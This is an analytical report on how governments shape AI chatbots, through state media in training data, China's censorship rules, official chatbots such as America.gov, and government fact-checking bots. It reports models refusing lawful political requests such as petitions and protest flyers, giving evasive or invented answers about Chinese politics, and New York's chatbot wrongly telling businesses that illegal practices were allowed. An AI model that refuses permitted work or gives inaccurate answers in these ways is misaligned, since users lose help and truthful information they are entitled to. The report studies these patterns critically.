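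The shift came in two jumps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled. From late 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers barring web crawlers. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that chatbots that search the web as they answer also often send users to state media, because it is free, whereas prominent Western outlets charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers. Publishers have good reason not to give their work away to companies that may replace them, but each one that withdraws increases the share of the remaining material that comes from governments that publish for free.

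The 93 per cent figure also depends on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control, and applied its 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. The United States has more English pages in the dataset than any other country, so this change affects the total. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

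In less widely written languages, state media can be a large share of the text a model learns from. It supplies 17.8 per cent of the web pages in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets. But it supplies 7.7 per cent in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8 per cent in Māori, all from independent broadcasters. Public funding for text in a small language can therefore serve its speakers well if the publisher is free to contradict the government.

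Li and colleagues found that state media made up only 0.2 per cent of the Chinese-language pages in the dataset, far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. If only 12 per cent of that copied text was on government or news sites, those sites account for about 0.2 per cent of the documents. The close match may be partly luck, because the two teams used different training sets.

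### Answers drawn from one state's media

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model retrieves state media while answering a question. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories (for example, which country Crimea belongs to) and asked them in the languages of the countries that claim each territory. Russian state media writes that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media writes that Russia annexed it. In one setup, the model could retrieve articles only from the country whose language the question was in. In another, it could retrieve them from every country with a claim.

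When the model retrieved articles from a single country, its answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with the state's English-language articles, which are aimed at foreigners. Li and colleagues measured bias as the relative difference in accuracy between answers in the language of the country that controls a territory and answers in the languages of rival claimants. That difference exceeded 100 per cent for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R.

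Pooling the rivals' articles made every model more consistent across languages and less biased, but it also produced the lowest agreement with the answer key of any arrangement, perhaps because the competing justifications drew the models away from answers they would otherwise have given. One side can also supply far more of the pool than the other. In a related comparison of the two countries' controlled outlets, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English-language articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine.

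Wikipedia was both the answer key and one of the sources tested, so the comparison favors it. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised agreement with the key in seven of eight settings, while retrieving from state media lowered it in eight of sixteen and raised it in two. Some of these disputes also have no neutral answer. The models were old by 2026, and newer ones may treat a partisan source more cautiously. The most important result for official chatbots is that a model given only one party's account of a dispute tends to repeat it, and this result does not depend on the quality of the answer key.

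### China's rules for chatbots

A government can also regulate the answers directly, as China did in 2023 with its interim measures on generative AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes these measures as an extension of the country's internet censorship. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Companies must also use lawful training data and retrain models that produce banned content. Article 21 makes violations punishable under several existing laws.

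As with social media, companies do the censoring and the regulator checks their work. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Registration does not certify that a chatbot is truthful, but every registered chatbot has satisfied the same censor, so having many to choose from gives citizens little protection. The government can capture the standard in this way without owning any of the chatbots.

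To test how models behave under these rules, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere. They repeated the questions in 100 separate conversations with nearly every model. The questions came from sources such as events China had censored on social media and Wikipedia pages it had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8 per cent of the time.

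When the Chinese models did answer, between 8 and 22 per cent of their answers were completely inaccurate, against 6 to 10 per cent for the other models. Some disputed the premise of the question. Others left out the essential fact; one answer described how the government manages the internet without mentioning that it blocks foreign sites. A few were inventions, such as one that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu acknowledge that ordinary hallucination may explain part of this. The inventions and omissions hinder error correction more than the refusals do, because a user who is refused an answer at least knows that something is missing.

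Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Training text is one possible explanation, since decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese web. But if it were the whole explanation, the language of the question should matter more than where the model came from. On 30 less sensitive questions, such as ones about regulations and historical events, the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank considerably, which makes a general lack of skill or money an unlikely cause.

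The timing is also consistent with regulation increasing refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the measures took effect in August 2023, and it had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models. But ChatGLM's academic origins may also have contributed to its low rate. Pan and Xu stress that they compared existing models at particular moments and did not establish that regulation caused the difference.

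### One request, different countries

A comparison between companies can't rule out that one of them is just more cautious. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had one version about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place, and only the names of the cities and the government differed.

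| Developer | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

*Share of English-language requests that the models refused, from Liu and colleagues*

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain this difference, because only the place changed. A simpler comparison in the same paper, without this control, was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues estimated that, relative to the US models, the Chinese models held back 18 percentage points more on political requests than on other harmful ones. This gap could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out two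 of the US models.

The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise others more often (60 per cent) than requests that only expressed an opinion (33 per cent). The increase was about as large when the mobilisation supported the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tended to leave criticism up and remove posts that could mobilise people.

But the models were less selective than those censors. They refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised the government without trying to organise people, although three of the four could reliably tell criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify the requests. Liu and colleagues point out that rulers tolerate some criticism because it tells them what is going wrong. A model that won't help a citizen write a complaint cuts off reports that a censor might have wanted officials to see.

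Tests that count only refusals can miss much of this. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, refusals depended far less on whether the request concerned China. But 23 per cent of the political answers were evasive, compared with 2 per cent in English, offering, for example, heavily qualified advice or a referral to official channels. Anyone auditing an official chatbot would have to look for evasive answers as well, in each language its users speak.

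The experiment does not show whether the rules, the training text or a company's own caution caused the pattern, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it does. The experiment also used requests for help with writing and organising, not for facts.

### Foreign speech laws in American models

The US models in that experiment also refused more often when a request concerned China. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a similar pattern across a larger set of countries. The Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models from US companies and DeepSeek to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent of those about five freer countries. The requests came from Australia, where none of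 the restrictive laws apply.

Refusals differed a great deal between companies. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand but wrote every one about Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests about any country. A company can therefore evidently avoid such uneven refusals, whatever their cause.

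The Board could not determine what caused the refusals. Some models cited Thai law against insulting the king, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause. The refusals may come from training text, from a company's instructions to respect local law, or from concern for the safety of someone handing out flyers. Osmonbekov notes that neither the Board's results nor those of Waight and colleagues show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. Whatever the cause, a foreign speech law still limits what a chatbot will write for a user in Sydney or Toronto.

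### Who decides what to filter

Developers can remove state text from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this for a model covering 34 European languages. The company began with lists of banned websites, citing the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator, which restricts access to sites that spread Russian propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained a good deal of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, so the company sorted it by topic into 200 clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. These clusters held about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

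The second step is understandable given the findings on Chinese text, because a list of banned sites misses wording that has spread elsewhere. But a topic filter removes text regardless of its viewpoint, so it discards a Russian historian's account of Stalin's purges and an exile's reporting on the war along with the Kremlin's version. A model trained on what is left may have less slant, or it may only have less information about the subjects on which Russian speakers most need an independent source. Bergmanis and colleagues compared their base model with others on five benchmarks, which cover grammar, reading, knowledge and reasoning but not political slant.

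A regulator, a company and a research database could each define state-controlled media differently. A developer who removed every outlet that State Media Monitor rated as controlled in 2025 from its training data would lose Voice of America as well as Russia's RT, but using the previous year's ratings would have kept Voice of America in. The same rule would remove about a tenth of the available web text in Uyghur. It would also make the model less able to explain what a government claims, which people need to know even when the claim is false.

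Latvia's regulator drew up its list to restrict access to websites, but once developers use such a list to filter training data, the regulator influences what models learn without any law on AI. China's requirement that training data be lawful gives its government a similar power on a much larger scale. The two governments are not alike, and Latvia has good grounds for keeping war propaganda out of a model. But filtering needs separate safeguards in both countries: a published list, reasons for each entry, and a way for an outlet to challenge its inclusion.

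Matching documents to known state scripts, as Waight and colleagues did, would be more precise than removing whole topics, but it requires a collection of scripts that few researchers have for any country. Developers could also add text from independent sources, though they would probably have to pay for it because many publishers now block their crawlers.

### Official systems that retrieve only government pages

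In a commercial model's training text, one government's wording competes with everything else on the web. An official chatbot that retrieves only government pages removes that competition. GOV.UK Chat works this way, and America.gov relies on federal sources. In the experiment on territorial disputes, answers tilted most when each model was limited to one country's media, the condition closest to this design.

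The comparison exaggerates the danger for most questions. State media writes about Crimea to persuade readers, whereas a government publishes a page on vehicle tax so that drivers know what they owe. The problem is largely confined to questions where the government is a party to the dispute.

Official systems have one clear advantage over commercial ones, because a chatbot that carries the government's name and links to its pages shows where its claims come from. Waight and colleagues worry most that training separates a government's claims from their source, so that propaganda reaches readers as neutral information. A reader who sees that an account of a welfare reform comes from the welfare ministry can discount it, as the participants in Singapore seem to have done with the government's fact-checks.

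Knowing which source a chatbot used doesn't tell readers what that source leaves out. The Chinese models that avoided a subject most likely did so because their makers had trained or instructed them to. A chatbot limited to government pages can give the same evasive answer without being instructed to. If a ministry never publishes an evaluation of its job-training scheme, or takes a critical one off its website, the chatbot can retrieve only the pages that describe the scheme's aims, though every sentence of its answer may still be accurate.

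An operator could find such gaps with the method that Waight and colleagues used for languages. The operator would ask two versions of the chatbot the same questions, with one version limited to government pages and the other also able to retrieve court rulings, academic evaluations and press reports. Readers who did not know which version gave each answer would then mark where the answers differed. The two versions should agree almost completely on passport fees, but a large difference on any other subject would show that government pages alone are not enough for that subject.

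## Official chatbots in the United States

America.gov accidentally let outsiders make a rough version of that comparison. Over two days in September 2026, people who asked it the same question at different times, or from different places, sometimes got an answer and sometimes a refusal.

President Donald Trump unveiled the site on the morning of 29 September. Scribner reports that the National Design Studio, a White House team, built it and that the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, operates it. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the studio's creation, its purpose is to improve the usability and look of federal services. Unlike a statistics office, neither body is in the habit of publishing figures that presidents dislike. According to the site, "the accuracy of our answers is never influenced by third parties", but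 this assurance does not cover influence by the government itself.

### Official records against the president

In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) compared the chatbot's first answers with Trump's recent speeches. Two days before the launch, Trump had repeated that grocery prices had "come way down" since Joe Biden's presidency. On the morning of the launch, the chatbot replied that prices "have not fallen sharply since January 2025" and cited Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing a rise.

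Trump had also claimed that "tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt" under Biden. The chatbot cited 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law for family farms. That count covers only one year and one kind of bankruptcy, so it does not disprove the claim on its own. But for the claim to be true, there would have to be more than a hundred uncounted bankruptcies for each one the chatbot cited.

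The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, looked at the chatbot's first-day answers on immigration and elections. It found that the chatbot "generally provided evidence-based answers backed by government records", even where the records contradicted the administration, according to The Straits Times.

Critics could use these answers because they came from the president's own website. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted a screenshot of the statement that Biden had won in 2020, with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration." The president's supporters would have found it easier to call a newspaper biased for printing the same facts.

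A chatbot can check claims this way only against what agencies publish. The chatbot could contradict the claim about groceries because the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects and publishes food prices every month. Trump dismissed the bureau's head in August 2025 after weak jobs figures. If a successor stopped publishing a data series, a chatbot limited to federal pages would eventually lack the data to answer questions that depend on it.

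### Two days of answers and refusals

The refusals began within hours. Scribner's report, out by early afternoon on launch day, already mentioned that the chatbot had started declining some political questions. Put together, the press accounts give this sequence:

| When | Question | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Grocery prices | Answer | Legum |
| 29 September, by early afternoon | Some political questions | Refusal | Scribner |
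| 29 September, afternoon | Grocery prices | Refusal | Legum |
| 29 September, evening | Similar questions | Answers | Legum |
| 30 September, from about 9.15 a.m. | Who won in 2020, the 6 January attack, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refusals for some users; others learned that Biden won | Lotz |
| 30 September | Voter fraud in 2020 | Refusal | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Answer ("No") | The Straits Times |
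| 30 September, late afternoon | The same three questions as that morning | Answers | Lotz |

On launch day the White House told Daniel Dale, CNN's fact-checker, that the chatbot would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). Dale reported the next morning that it seemed to have changed and no longer corrected the president's false claims. In its fuller statement, the White House said that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". That statement does not show whether the administration had stopped the chatbot from making those corrections.

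Some coverage claimed more than the evidence showed. Raw Story's headline, *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), states as fact what the article says only appeared to have happened. Legum wrote that the chatbot "was censored", inferring this from its refusals. He may be correct, but he also reported that the answers came back the same evening.

### What might have caused the refusals

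The refusals on 30 September had similar wording. One user read that the chatbot did not provide "political commentary, including election results", and another that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". On launch day, the site's list of common questions already ruled out "campaign or party information". So an instruction or filter against political content almost certainly existed. It could have been there from the start, with the models applying it unevenly, or somebody could have added or tightened it after launch.

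The former federal technology official David Nesting suggested uneven application to Lotz as an explanation. It explains the refusals to answer questions about the election better than the refusal on grocery prices, because a price index is a plain official fact. But a question that mentions Trump's claim looks more political than one that asks only for the index.

Chance alone poorly explains the refusals on the morning of 30 September. Lotz asked about the election, 6 January and Obama's birthplace and got three refusals, as did an editor in New Jersey who asked the same questions. If each response had an even chance of being a refusal, six in a row would happen only once in 64 attempts. But the six may not have been independent, since the site could have given both people the same stored responses. Reporters are also more likely to write about a run of refusals than about a mix of refusals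 and answers.

Responses depended partly on wording. A colleague in Florida got different responses when he asked who won the election and when he asked what federal sources said about who won. But mentioning documents did not reliably avoid a refusal, because a question about what official documents said of 6 January still got one. Wording also cannot explain why the same question about voter fraud got an answer one day and a refusal the next.

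If the site sent some questions to Gemini and others to Grok, that could explain why people in different states got different results at the same moment. It would explain the swings over time only if the share of questions going to each model had also shifted. The site could have repeated a stored refusal for up to two hours, but a model or filter must have produced that refusal first.

A change of instructions fits the timing best, because the refusals started on the day that reporters publicised the contradictions. But this explanation would mean that somebody imposed and lifted a block twice within about a day and a half. Engineers adjusting a new product in a hurry might do that, and they might also release a change to some users before others.

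It seems more likely than not that somebody changed the settings during the two days. It is harder to say whether anyone meant to protect the president, because an engineer told only to keep the chatbot out of party politics could have caused the same refusals.

### Why more testing would not have settled it

If a chatbot refuses a certain question 40 per cent of the time and nobody changes it, a person who asks once before a suspected change and once after will see an answer followed by a refusal 24 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.4). If somebody did raise the refusal rate from 20 to 60 per cent, the same pattern would appear 48 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6). Seeing an answer and then a refusal therefore only doubles the odds that the chatbot was changed.

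Twenty tries on each side would be far more informative. If 4 of the first 20 and 12 of the next 20 were refusals, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty.

America.gov's stored answers interfere with this test. To be sure of twenty fresh responses to a single wording, a tester would have to spread them over about 38 hours, longer than the whole episode lasted. Rewording the prompt avoids the stored copies but makes wording a possible cause again. The GSA could have answered the question quickly by comparing its settings on the two days. It did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about the guardrails.

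The grocery question shows how easily an operator can withdraw a check. The price figures presumably stayed on the statistics bureau's own website all Tuesday afternoon, where anyone who knew that the bureau calls groceries "food at home" could still have looked them up. But the chatbot site is meant for people who do not know such things.

### The executive order and the plans for 2027

Trump also signed an executive order on launch day, summarised in Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). The order calls America.gov "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government" and covers services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. One clause promises that the "super intelligence" used with the site will be accurate, reliable and transparent. Another order in the same issue of the official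 gazette tells officials to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House budget office has 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell agencies how to carry out the America.gov order.

Supporters point to how badly the existing services work. Ough (2026), in *America.gov is taking on dysfunctional bureaucracy*, argues that other Western countries have modernised their online services while American ones remain "maddeningly clunky", and that processing a federal worker's retirement can take months. Having one place to ask questions is an improvement for someone waiting that long, regardless of how the chatbot answers questions about elections.

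Better chatbot answers will not shorten the wait for benefits. *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026) describes a proposal by former officials to change the systems that decide who is eligible for benefits and enrol those who are. These systems matter for accuracy as well as speed, because a chatbot can quote a benefit rule correctly while the system that processes the claim applies it wrongly.

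In 2027 the site is supposed to move "from answers to actions", as Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, put it. People would use it to enrol in Medicare, for instance. Some errors should then become easier to notice, because a rejected application is harder to miss than a wrong sentence, but others will be harder to notice. If the chatbot helps someone fill in a form but never mentions an allowance she could have claimed, the omission won't get her application rejected, and she'll have no reason to complain.

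The plans also affect whether the operator can reach people who got a wrong answer. It cannot do so now, because it promises on the site's privacy page not to use web tracking or save conversations. Under the order, Login.gov, the government's identity service, will handle signing in. This would let the GSA send corrections to the people affected, but only if it kept a record of what the chatbot told each of them. Many people would reasonably object to a government file of their questions about illness or immigration. Keeping only the answers that led to an application would cover many of the most harmful mistakes with a much smaller file.

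### Grok and the dietary guidelines

The National Design Studio had already built realfood.gov, the nutrition site that sent visitors to Grok in February 2026. Grok contradicted the government's dietary guidelines because it was the ordinary public version of the chatbot and was not limited to government sources. America.gov, by contrast, contradicted the president because it drew on federal records.

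The guidelines, which the administration had released in January, recommend 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day for each kilogram of body weight. When Mullin gave Grok her age, height and weight, it recommended 0.8 grams, the long-standing official allowance. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, that is 56 grams a day instead of 84 to 112. Grok also advised limiting red meat, while the new food pyramid prominently featured steak.

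The two recommendations conflicted less than they appeared to. When Mullin added that she did strength training four days a week, Grok's recommendation moved close to the new guidelines. Nutritionists told her that the lower figure is the minimum for a sedentary person and the higher range suits people who exercise regularly. The scientific report behind the guidelines, which realfood.gov linked to, found that American adults already eat about 1 gram per kilogram on average and that deficiency is rare. A careful reader could have reconciled the recommendations using this information, but most visitors would have seen two different figures from sources the government had sent them to, without an explanation of the difference.

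After reporters asked about the arrangement, the site removed Grok's name but kept the link. The new text read "Use AI to get real answers about real food", according to 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*. The change made the page less informative, because visitors had to open the link to learn which company was responsible for the answers and decide how far to trust it.

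The company also stood to gain from the link. Visitors could ask only a few questions before Grok prompted them to sign up, and its paid plans cost up to $300 a month. Donald Moynihan, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, said the arrangement "trades on public trust in the government" to find Elon Musk more users. The White House defended the link by saying that people may use any model they like, which is true but does not explain why the site linked only to Grok.

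404 Media got alarming replies by asking absurd questions, such as which part of the human body is the most nutritious. Few people seeking meal advice will ask that, but the replies suggest that nobody had added filters to the chatbot for giving nutrition advice to the public.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services, to explain local rules to business owners. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash, all of which city or state law forbids.

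Nobody had steered these answers, and no official had an interest in defending them. The law was public, and reporters found the mistakes by asking simple questions. Mayor Eric Adams admitted the chatbot was wrong in places but kept it running as a pilot, with warnings not to treat its answers as legal advice. It was still running in January 2026, when his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money.

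Ordinary use was unlikely to expose these errors because the answers harmed people other than those who asked. A restaurant owner who is told that he may keep some of the tips has no reason to doubt it and benefits from believing it. The waiter who loses the money never sees the conversation. A rating button under each answer would not have helped much, since the satisfied owner would have been the one using it. To catch such mistakes, a city would need testers from tenants' groups and unions as well as from the businesses the chatbot was meant for.

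### The order against "woke" AI

Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

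The White House budget office issued guidance on these principles in December 2025. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), agencies must determine whether a model complies before they buy it, and a company that falls short may risk its contract. Sellers closer to the model's developer should generally be able to supply more information. The guidance advises agencies to avoid, where possible, demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). It also applies the principles to image and voice tools.

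There is a fair case for such rules, since a government that pays for a model can reasonably object if the developer has quietly slanted it. The clause on uncertainty is also good. In the experiments on film details, people with access to AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and a chatbot that admitted its doubts might restore some of that caution.

Critics worry about who applies the rules. Some experts fear that the order could chill free speech, according to Government Executive. The order names only one example of a dogma, one that the president's opponents tend to favour, so a company hoping for federal contracts can guess which mistakes officials will look for. The guidance does not remove this problem. A company's documents can show how it tested a model, but the government, as the customer, still has to decide which answer to a disputed question is true.

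A rule that named no ideology and relied on outside testers would be easier to defend. The testers could check whether a model gives the same kind of answer when the parties in a question are swapped. A model that lists the failures of one president's economic policy but declines to do so for another's would fail, and the testers would not have to judge either policy.

The principles also do little about America.gov's refusals. They govern the models that companies sell, not the instructions an operator can add afterwards. A refusal to discuss the 2020 election is not a false statement, so it may not breach the truth-seeking principle. The order lets companies show their neutrality by disclosing a model's system prompt, but America.gov's chatbot would not disclose its instructions when Lotz asked for them.

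### State laws and "truthful outputs"

Another order, from December 2025, uses the idea of truthful AI against state governments. It argues that state laws increasingly require companies to embed ideological bias in their models (Federal Register, 2025). Its example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it suggests "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

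The order requires the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state laws, including any that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". States with laws on the list can lose part of their federal broadband money, and a new task force at the Justice Department can sue them. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The reasoning is that a company deceives its customers if it changes a truthful answer to satisfy a state.

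Supporters mostly stress the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. Trump said that companies would give up if they "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states". Some of the sharpest critics were on his own side. Axios reports that several Republican governors and populist conservatives saw the policy as a gift to AI companies at the expense of states' rights. Earlier in 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar measure from a budget bill.

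The order does not define "truthful". This hardly matters for plain facts, and a state law that made chatbots misreport an election result should be struck down. But Colorado's law covers systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, for example, and their outputs are mostly predictions. A prediction that an applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying a loan is accurate if about 70 per cent of similar applicants repay. If a state makes the lender change the figure to 80 per cent for some groups, the result may well be less accurate. But if a hiring system learned from managers who passed over capable women, its scores predict whom those managers would have chosen rather than who would do the job well, and a correction could make them more accurate. Deciding whether a law makes a company "alter truthful outputs" therefore requires evidence about each system.

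The order asks White House advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, but tells them to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on "state government procurement and use of AI". A state could still run its own chatbot and set its own conditions for the model behind it. Residents who asked both the state and federal chatbots about Medicaid, which the two governments fund jointly, might notice a mistake in either.

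The two 2025 orders restrict what companies may build into the models they sell to the government and what states may require of AI companies. An agency could have refused to buy a model trained to avoid the 2020 election, and federal lawyers could have gone to court if a state had required such training. Neither order covers a federal agency that instructs its own chatbot to avoid the topic. That leaves the America.gov order's promise of accuracy and transparency. The budget office could give that promise some force in its December memo, for example by requiring the GSA to publish the chatbot's instructions and a record of changes to them.

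## Official fact-checkers and national models in other countries

Under the American orders, the government judges whether its own chatbot is accurate. Some governments elsewhere also judge whether other people's statements are true. Malaysia's communications regulator runs a fact-checking chatbot, India tried to attach legal penalties to a government unit's verdicts, and Russia sponsors fact-checkers that defend its account of the war in Ukraine. These bodies differ in who chooses their sources, who can contest a verdict, what happens to a statement they call false, and whether other fact-checkers can keep working.

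### Malaysia's fact-checker on WhatsApp

Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, launched the Artificial Intelligence Fact-Check Assistant (AIFA) on 28 January 2025. People can send the chatbot a doubtful WhatsApp message and ask whether it is true. AIFA works in Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil, and at its launch it could check only text. Fahmi said that people often forward WhatsApp messages without checking them and that some fakes look official (Malay Mail, 2025).

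There is a good case for such a service. The social media analyst Sara Chinnasamy points out in The Star's *Experts* that WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so neither the company nor outside fact-checkers can verify them. With a chatbot, recipients can check a rumour without waiting for someone else to notice it. The government is also the right body to ask whether a notice about a government payment is forged.

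AIFA compares messages with "reliable sources", according to New Straits Times (2025). The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the regulator that runs AIFA, chooses those sources, and Malaysiakini's *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy* reports that it will keep adding to them. This is fine for checking forged notices, but if a message accuses MCMC of having a news report taken down without good reason, AIFA checks the accusation against sources that MCMC itself chose.

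Malaysian journalists raised this problem as soon as AIFA appeared. Radzi Razak, of the journalists' group Gerakan Media Merdeka, told Free Malaysia Today (*AI chatbots risk bias, censorship, say journalists*) that governments had used laws to silence critics before, and that an official chatbot could play down certain issues or label fair criticism as fake news. Low Boon Tat, president of the National Union of Journalists, wanted independent oversight, for example by a coalition of academics, civil servants and international organisations. Such a body could hear complaints about verdicts, and that matters more than who writes the software.

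Wathshlah Naidu, who directs the Centre for Independent Journalism, welcomed AIFA but asked for a clear definition of disinformation and for safeguards against MCMC becoming the sole arbiter of truth. She also told The Star that Malaysia's data protection law exempts the government. Anyone who sends AIFA a rumour about a minister gives that message and their phone number to a government agency, so people may decide not to ask about the subjects on which they most need a check.

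MCMC also asks platforms to remove false posts. In 2024 it requested the removal of 19,546 items, and platforms removed 17,245 of them, according to Free Malaysia Today. That is more than two-thirds of the 25,114 removals since 2020. An AIFA verdict does not have to lead to a removal request, but MCMC is responsible for both. If a verdict is wrong and the post is removed, readers lose the text they would need to show the error.

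The chatbot received 57,782 queries in roughly its first four weeks, or about 2,140 a day, according to The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* (2025). Jikur's *AIFA* (2026) reports that the regulator was still promoting it in June 2026. When MCMC took AIFA offline for two hours of maintenance in January 2026, it sent people to Sebenarnya.my, its older fact-checking website, according to Bernama's *AIFA Service On WhatsApp Faces Temporary Disruption* (2026). Keeping the website helps with correcting errors, because everyone can see and dispute a verdict published there, whereas AIFA replies to one person in private.

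Query counts measure demand for AIFA but not its accuracy. To judge AIFA, outsiders would need to know how many of its verdicts were wrong, on which subjects, and how long MCMC took to correct them. MCMC has said it will study patterns in users' questions and write guidance based on them. Publishing a list of corrected verdicts as well would take little extra work.

Routine answers from another Malaysian government chatbot, MyGOV AI, are much easier to check. *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong* (2026), by the technology site SoyaCincau, describes how the chatbot got some basic questions wrong in August 2026. The reporters could tell because anyone can look up the right answers. They also had the chatbot search government records for their own traffic summonses, which it can do once a user agrees to share an identity card number. Outsiders can't check that kind of answer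 for other people. If MyGOV AI wrongly tells a driver that she has no unpaid fines, only she and the agency can discover the error, and she has no reason to check.

### India's rule on "fake or false or misleading" posts

India's government tried to make platforms liable for ignoring its fact-checkers, which Malaysia's launch of the AIFA chatbot did not do. Indian law normally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. This protection is known as safe harbour. An amendment of 6 April 2023 required platforms to make "reasonable efforts" not to host information about "any business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that kept such a post would lose its safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and an association of magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay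 High Court.

The government's best argument was that it knows the facts about its own work. If a post announces a new tax or a cancelled exam, the ministry concerned can say at once whether this is true, while a court could take years. The government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, added that the platforms themselves had asked the government to step in. He also argued that the unit's decisions would not be final, because a platform could leave a post up and defend it if somebody sued, and the court would then decide what was true.

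Justice Gautam Patel, one of the two judges who first heard *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*, set out these arguments and rejected them (Patel, 2024). He found that the rule treated posts about the government more harshly than any others. On other subjects, a platform was at risk only if a user had knowingly and intentionally spread something patently false. On government business, the unit's finding was enough, regardless of what the user knew or intended or how obvious the falsehood was.

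That finding could apply to a wide range of speech. The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity agency, already had a fact-check unit, which counted as misleading any partly true or selective presentation of facts that deceives the reader. Most political argument involves selecting facts, and opponents usually think the selection is deceptive. The finding could also apply to satire like Kamra's, which exaggerates the news for comic effect.

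The government also said the unit would compare a post with the evidence "on record with the Government" and then decide whether the post was correct. An official chatbot that retrieves only government pages uses the same method. This method catches a forged circular, but it also marks a reporter's accurate findings as incorrect when the records omit them or get them wrong.

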